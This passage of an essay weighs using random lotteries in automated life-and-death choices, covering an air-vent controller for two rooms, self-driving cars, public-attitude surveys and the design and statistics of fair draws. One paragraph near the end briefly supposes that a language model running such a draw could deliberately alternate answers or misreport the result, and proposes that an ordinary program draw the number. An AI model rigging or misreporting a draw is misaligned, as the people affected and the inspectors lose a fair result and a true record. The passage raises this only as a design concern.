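Another objection is that we owe reasons to the people affected. If a man in Room B dies, his daughter may ask why, and "the coin came up tails" sounds like a refusal to answer. But the controller tossed the coin for a reason, which is that his claim and the other person's were equally strong. A controller that settled ties by room number could give her no better answer. Her complaint is justified if the claims weren't equal. If her father had forty years to live and the other person had a week, tossing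 a coin ignored a reason to save him.

When Erdélyi and colleagues asked 207 people about AI systems that sentence criminals, 43 per cent wanted to force the systems to explain their conclusions in detail. The others preferred independent certification, letting the public test the systems on invented cases, or both. Certification and public testing suit a lottery well, because an inspector can test its odds even though nobody can explain why a particular draw came out as it did.

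A pedestrian who sees a car coming jumps the way she thinks it won't go, and that is harder to predict if the car picks a side at random. *Trolleys, crashes, and perception* describes a survey in which people preferred a self-driving car to stay in its lane and make an emergency stop by default, whether or not this did the most good. Unpredictability is a strong argument against random swerving, but it doesn't apply when nobody can react to the result, as in two sealed rooms or a hospital with one ventilator.

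### Who gets a ticket

Before a machine can draw lots, someone has to decide who is in the draw, and that decision may matter more than the result. Giving each human a ticket and each pig none ranks humans above pigs as firmly as a written ranking would. The other rules have the same problem, since adding up interests requires deciding how much each one counts. But a lottery can look neutral when it isn't, so the designer should publish who gets tickets and why.

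In 2017, the German government's ethics commission on automated and connected driving said that in an unavoidable accident, a self-driving car must not distinguish between people by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution. It also gave human life priority over all other interests, so harm to animals or property can never outweigh it. If the controller of the two rooms followed these rules, it would put the human in variant (iii) before any number of pigs, without a draw. A digital mind would presumably count as property.

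The commission was less clear about numbers. It prohibited offsetting one victim against another, but said that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. It considered the argument that a rule that lowers everyone's risk equally is in everyone's interest, because nobody knows beforehand who the victims will be. Its members couldn't agree on how far this argument applied. They also said that nobody can program a genuine choice between one life and another in a way that is beyond ethical question.

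The law that followed in 2021 kept the priority for human life and the ban on weighing people by personal characteristics, but it neither forbids nor requires saving the larger number. Tossing a coin between two pedestrians would seem to comply with that ban, though the ban doesn't require it.

### What the public thinks

Much of the evidence on public attitudes comes from the Moral Machine, a website where more than two million people made 40 million choices about whom a self-driving car should hit. *Trolleys, crashes, and perception* reports that the strongest preferences worldwide were for sparing humans over animals, sparing more lives, and sparing the young.

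Visitors to the website had to choose one side or the other. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, argue that this format made people seem to want unequal treatment. They asked eight general questions, each with three possible answers. One was whether cars should save children, save elderly people, or treat both equally. Equal treatment was the most popular answer to every question except the one about saving many or few.

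People who want equal treatment don't necessarily want a coin toss, since a car that ignores age and brakes in its lane also treats a child and a pensioner equally. Bigman and Gray left out the comparison between humans and animals, so their results aren't evidence against the Moral Machine's findings on that comparison.

*Autonomous systems in ethical dilemmas* (Bodenschatz, Uhl and Walkowitz, 2021) reports three studies, with 935 participants in all, that offered people a lottery. In the first, German students earned an average of €8.70 each for a tedious task. One member of each group of four then had to cancel the earnings of either one specific member or the other two, or let a computer choose between these options with equal chances. The losses were real for some deciders and imaginary for others. Deciders knew they would be told who had lost, so they could not use the computer to avoid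 finding out.

In the third study, Americans answered one of two questions online. Some decided whether a self-driving car should kill one pedestrian or two. Others decided which of two patients should get the only available specialist, a 50-year-old with a 75 per cent chance of survival or a 59-year-old with an 85 per cent chance.

| Choice | Participants | Harm one to spare two | Toss a coin |
|---|---|---|---|
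| Imaginary loss of earnings | 52 | 55.8% | 34.6% |
| Real loss of earnings | 50 | 48% | 46% |
| Self-driving car | 389 | 67.6% | 30.6% |
| Two patients | 372 | does not apply | 51.1% |

Bodenschatz and colleagues suggest that lotteries appeal more when the losses are real. But with about fifty deciders in each condition, a gap of 11 percentage points could easily be due to chance. The gap between the car case and the patients' case is much more reliable. It fits the view that lotteries are for cases where neither side clearly has the stronger claim, although the patients' case also differed in mentioning the pandemic.

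The second study tested whether people toss the coin for moral reasons or just to avoid choosing. Another 72 students divided 100 points among three deciders according to how moral their choices were. Half gave the most points to the decider who left it to chance, and 45.8 per cent to the one who harmed one person to spare two. Many people therefore think a lottery is morally right, though this doesn't prove that those who used one in the first study did so for that reason.

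These results support offering a lottery as a serious option, but not using one in every case. Bodenschatz and colleagues suggest that even utilitarians might accept rare coin tosses if doing so overcame resistance to a useful technology. But two thirds of the people asked about the car wanted it to save the two pedestrians, so using a coin toss might put off more people than it won over. None of the studies offered a weighted lottery or included an animal or a digital mind.

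The people deciding also had nothing to lose. Mayer, Bell and Buchner (2021), in *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas*, found that what people wanted a car to do depended strongly on whether they judged as a passenger, a pedestrian or an observer. Someone who would otherwise be certain to lose might welcome a coin toss. Bodenschatz and colleagues mention reports from Pennsylvania that patients who lost a lottery for a COVID-19 drug still supported the lottery. But Grinbaum says people in France call random draws for university places unfair.

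Support also seems to depend on the stakes. Erdélyi and colleagues found that people were happy to let a computer choose at random which passenger to remove from a flight, but wanted more human involvement when the choice was which pedestrian to harm. The researchers treated the lottery as given and asked who would randomise better, so the answers don't show how many people wanted a lottery.

### A draw, step by step

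A designer who has decided to use lotteries can build one in eight steps, each of which can go wrong.

1. List the beings and the options. A camera trained to recognise people may miss a hen, and no sensor will report a digital mind unless someone has decided that software belongs on the list. The controller may also overlook an option, such as opening a hatch between the rooms, that would save everyone.

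2. Remove any option that is worse for everyone than some other. For example, if the controller could send only half the usual air to one room, it should never do so. But this step relies on predictions. If the controller wrongly believes that splitting the air between the rooms would kill everyone, it will discard the best option.

3. Test whether the claims are equal or incomparable, and draw lots only if they are. Two patients of the same age and weight may look equal to the software until somebody reads their notes. The software may also treat a difference as real when it is only an error in measurement. It can't discover by itself that a human's life and a digital mind's life are incomparable, so people have to decide beforehand which comparisons to treat that way.

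4. Fix the chances. Equal claims call for equal chances, but incomparable claims have no ratio to copy, so an even split between them is only a convention. The way the controller counts options can also distort the odds. If two ducts lead to Room B and it counts each duct as an option, an equal draw among the options gives Room B two chances in three.

5. Commit to the chances publicly, before anyone knows who will be in which room. Otherwise the owner could adjust them to suit a friend. The drawback is that a published rule is easier to exploit. If the odds depend on headcount, people who know this will want company.

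6. Draw from a source that no party controls. This is harder than it sounds, because someone has to build, install and maintain the source.

7. Forbid redraws. If the owner of Room A could demand one more toss after losing, its chance would rise from a half to three quarters. But an absolute ban would send air to a winner who had already died. The rule therefore needs a few exceptions, and each gives someone a way to ask for another toss.

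8. Keep a record of the occupants, the odds, the source and the result. This lets an inspector check whether the controller followed the rule, but a single result can't prove that the toss was fair, because a coin with two heads would leave the same record.

### Where the random number comes from

Most programs that seem to produce random numbers calculate a long sequence from a starting number called a seed. In Orange's interview, the data analyst Frédéric Serval objects that such a sequence would be the same on a colleague's machine ten days later. Grinbaum replies that apparent randomness is enough, as long as users believe the choice is random. He reports that the computer scientist Serge Abiteboul disagrees and would accept only fundamental randomness, which a quantum device might supply.

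For the two rooms, the number must be unpredictable to anyone who could influence the outcome. A calculated sequence meets this condition if the seed is secret even from the designer. It isn't enough for users to believe that the number is unpredictable, because an installer who knew the seed could work out which room would win and send her friend there while everyone else went on trusting the draw.

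Hardware can instead take random numbers from a physical process, such as heat noise in a chip. Erdélyi and colleagues warn that some of these devices have proved less secure than expected, and that storing their output for later inspection may require large logs. They also worry that car owners would try to break into the generator to anticipate its decisions.

One safeguard is to combine numbers from parties who don't trust each other. Suppose the owners of the two rooms each seal a 0 or a 1 in an envelope, and Room A wins if the sum is odd. If even one of them chose by a fair toss, and neither could see the other's number first, each room has an equal chance. The owner who opens second could see that she is about to lose and refuse to open her envelope, so someone else should hold both. Nobody will have time to seal envelopes once the power has failed, so the parties would have to prepare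 a supply of numbers in advance and keep it secret until then.

A language model is a poor substitute for any of these sources. It assigns a probability to each possible next word, and other software then either picks a word at random according to those probabilities or takes the most likely one. If the model assigns 70 per cent to "heads" and 30 per cent to "tails", even a perfect random generator will produce heads 70 per cent of the time. If the software always takes the most likely word, the answer will be heads every time. GPT-4o tended to answer "A" when it had no clear preference, which suggests that such a bias is likely, although Mazeika and colleagues didn't ask it to toss a coin.

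The mathematician John von Neumann devised a way to get a fair result from a biased coin. You toss the coin twice, choose Room A for heads then tails and Room B for tails then heads, and start again if both tosses match. If one side comes up 70 per cent of the time, each mixed result has a probability of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, so the rooms have equal chances. But the second toss must be independent of the first, and a model that has its first answer in its context may deliberately alternate. It is simpler to have an ordinary program draw the number and operate the vent, so that the model can neither choose the result nor misreport it.

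### Ten thousand tosses

When a fair coin decides ten thousand independent cases, each side wins about 5,000 times. The standard deviation, which measures the typical distance from that average, is

√(10,000 × ½ × ½) = 50

so about 95 per cent of the time, each side's total falls between 4,900 and 5,100. Nobody can predict who will live in any one building, but the overall result is almost the same as under a quota of 5,000 each.

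This makes it harder to excuse a lottery by saying that chance decided. In variant (iii), a lottery by moral weight gives the human a 40 per cent chance of being saved instead of the three pigs. Over 10,000 power failures, 6,000 humans will die, give or take a hundred. A designer who would never approve a list of 6,000 buildings where the pigs would be saved instead of the human should hesitate to approve this lottery, because she knows that it will have nearly the same result.

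A lottery still has some advantages over a fixed list. Erdélyi and colleagues imagine a rock, paper, scissors tournament in which each robot can make only one move. Programming a third of the robots for each move gives the same proportions as random play, but only if nobody can find out which robot does what. Similarly, if half the buildings always favoured Room A, people would try to find out which ones. With independent tosses, there would be nothing to find out beforehand.

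All of this changes if every controller calculates its toss from the same seed. They then all ventilate Room A or all ventilate Room B. Each side still wins 5,000 times on average, but the standard deviation is 5,000 instead of 50. Smaller links between the tosses matter too. If any two of n fair tosses have a correlation of ρ, the standard deviation is

√(n/4 × (1 + (n − 1)ρ))

With ten thousand tosses, a correlation of just 0.01 raises it from 50 to about 500.

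A shared seed doesn't reduce any single person's chance, and in variant (i) it doesn't change how many people survive. But it matters if the rooms have something in common. If Room A is always where the night cleaners work, one toss could kill every night cleaner on duty when the power fails. A shared seed also brings back the problem of losing every time when the same being takes part in several draws. A hen in three draws for a painkiller has a one in eight chance of losing all three if the draws are independent, but a one in two chance if they share a seed and she is always on the same side.

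Giving each controller its own source solves this, but inspectors should check that the sources really are separate. Counting the results will immediately reveal ten thousand identical tosses, but will reveal a slight bias much less reliably. A coin with a 51 per cent chance of selecting Room A would be expected to select it 5,100 times in ten thousand tosses, and a fair coin reaches or exceeds that total about one time in forty.
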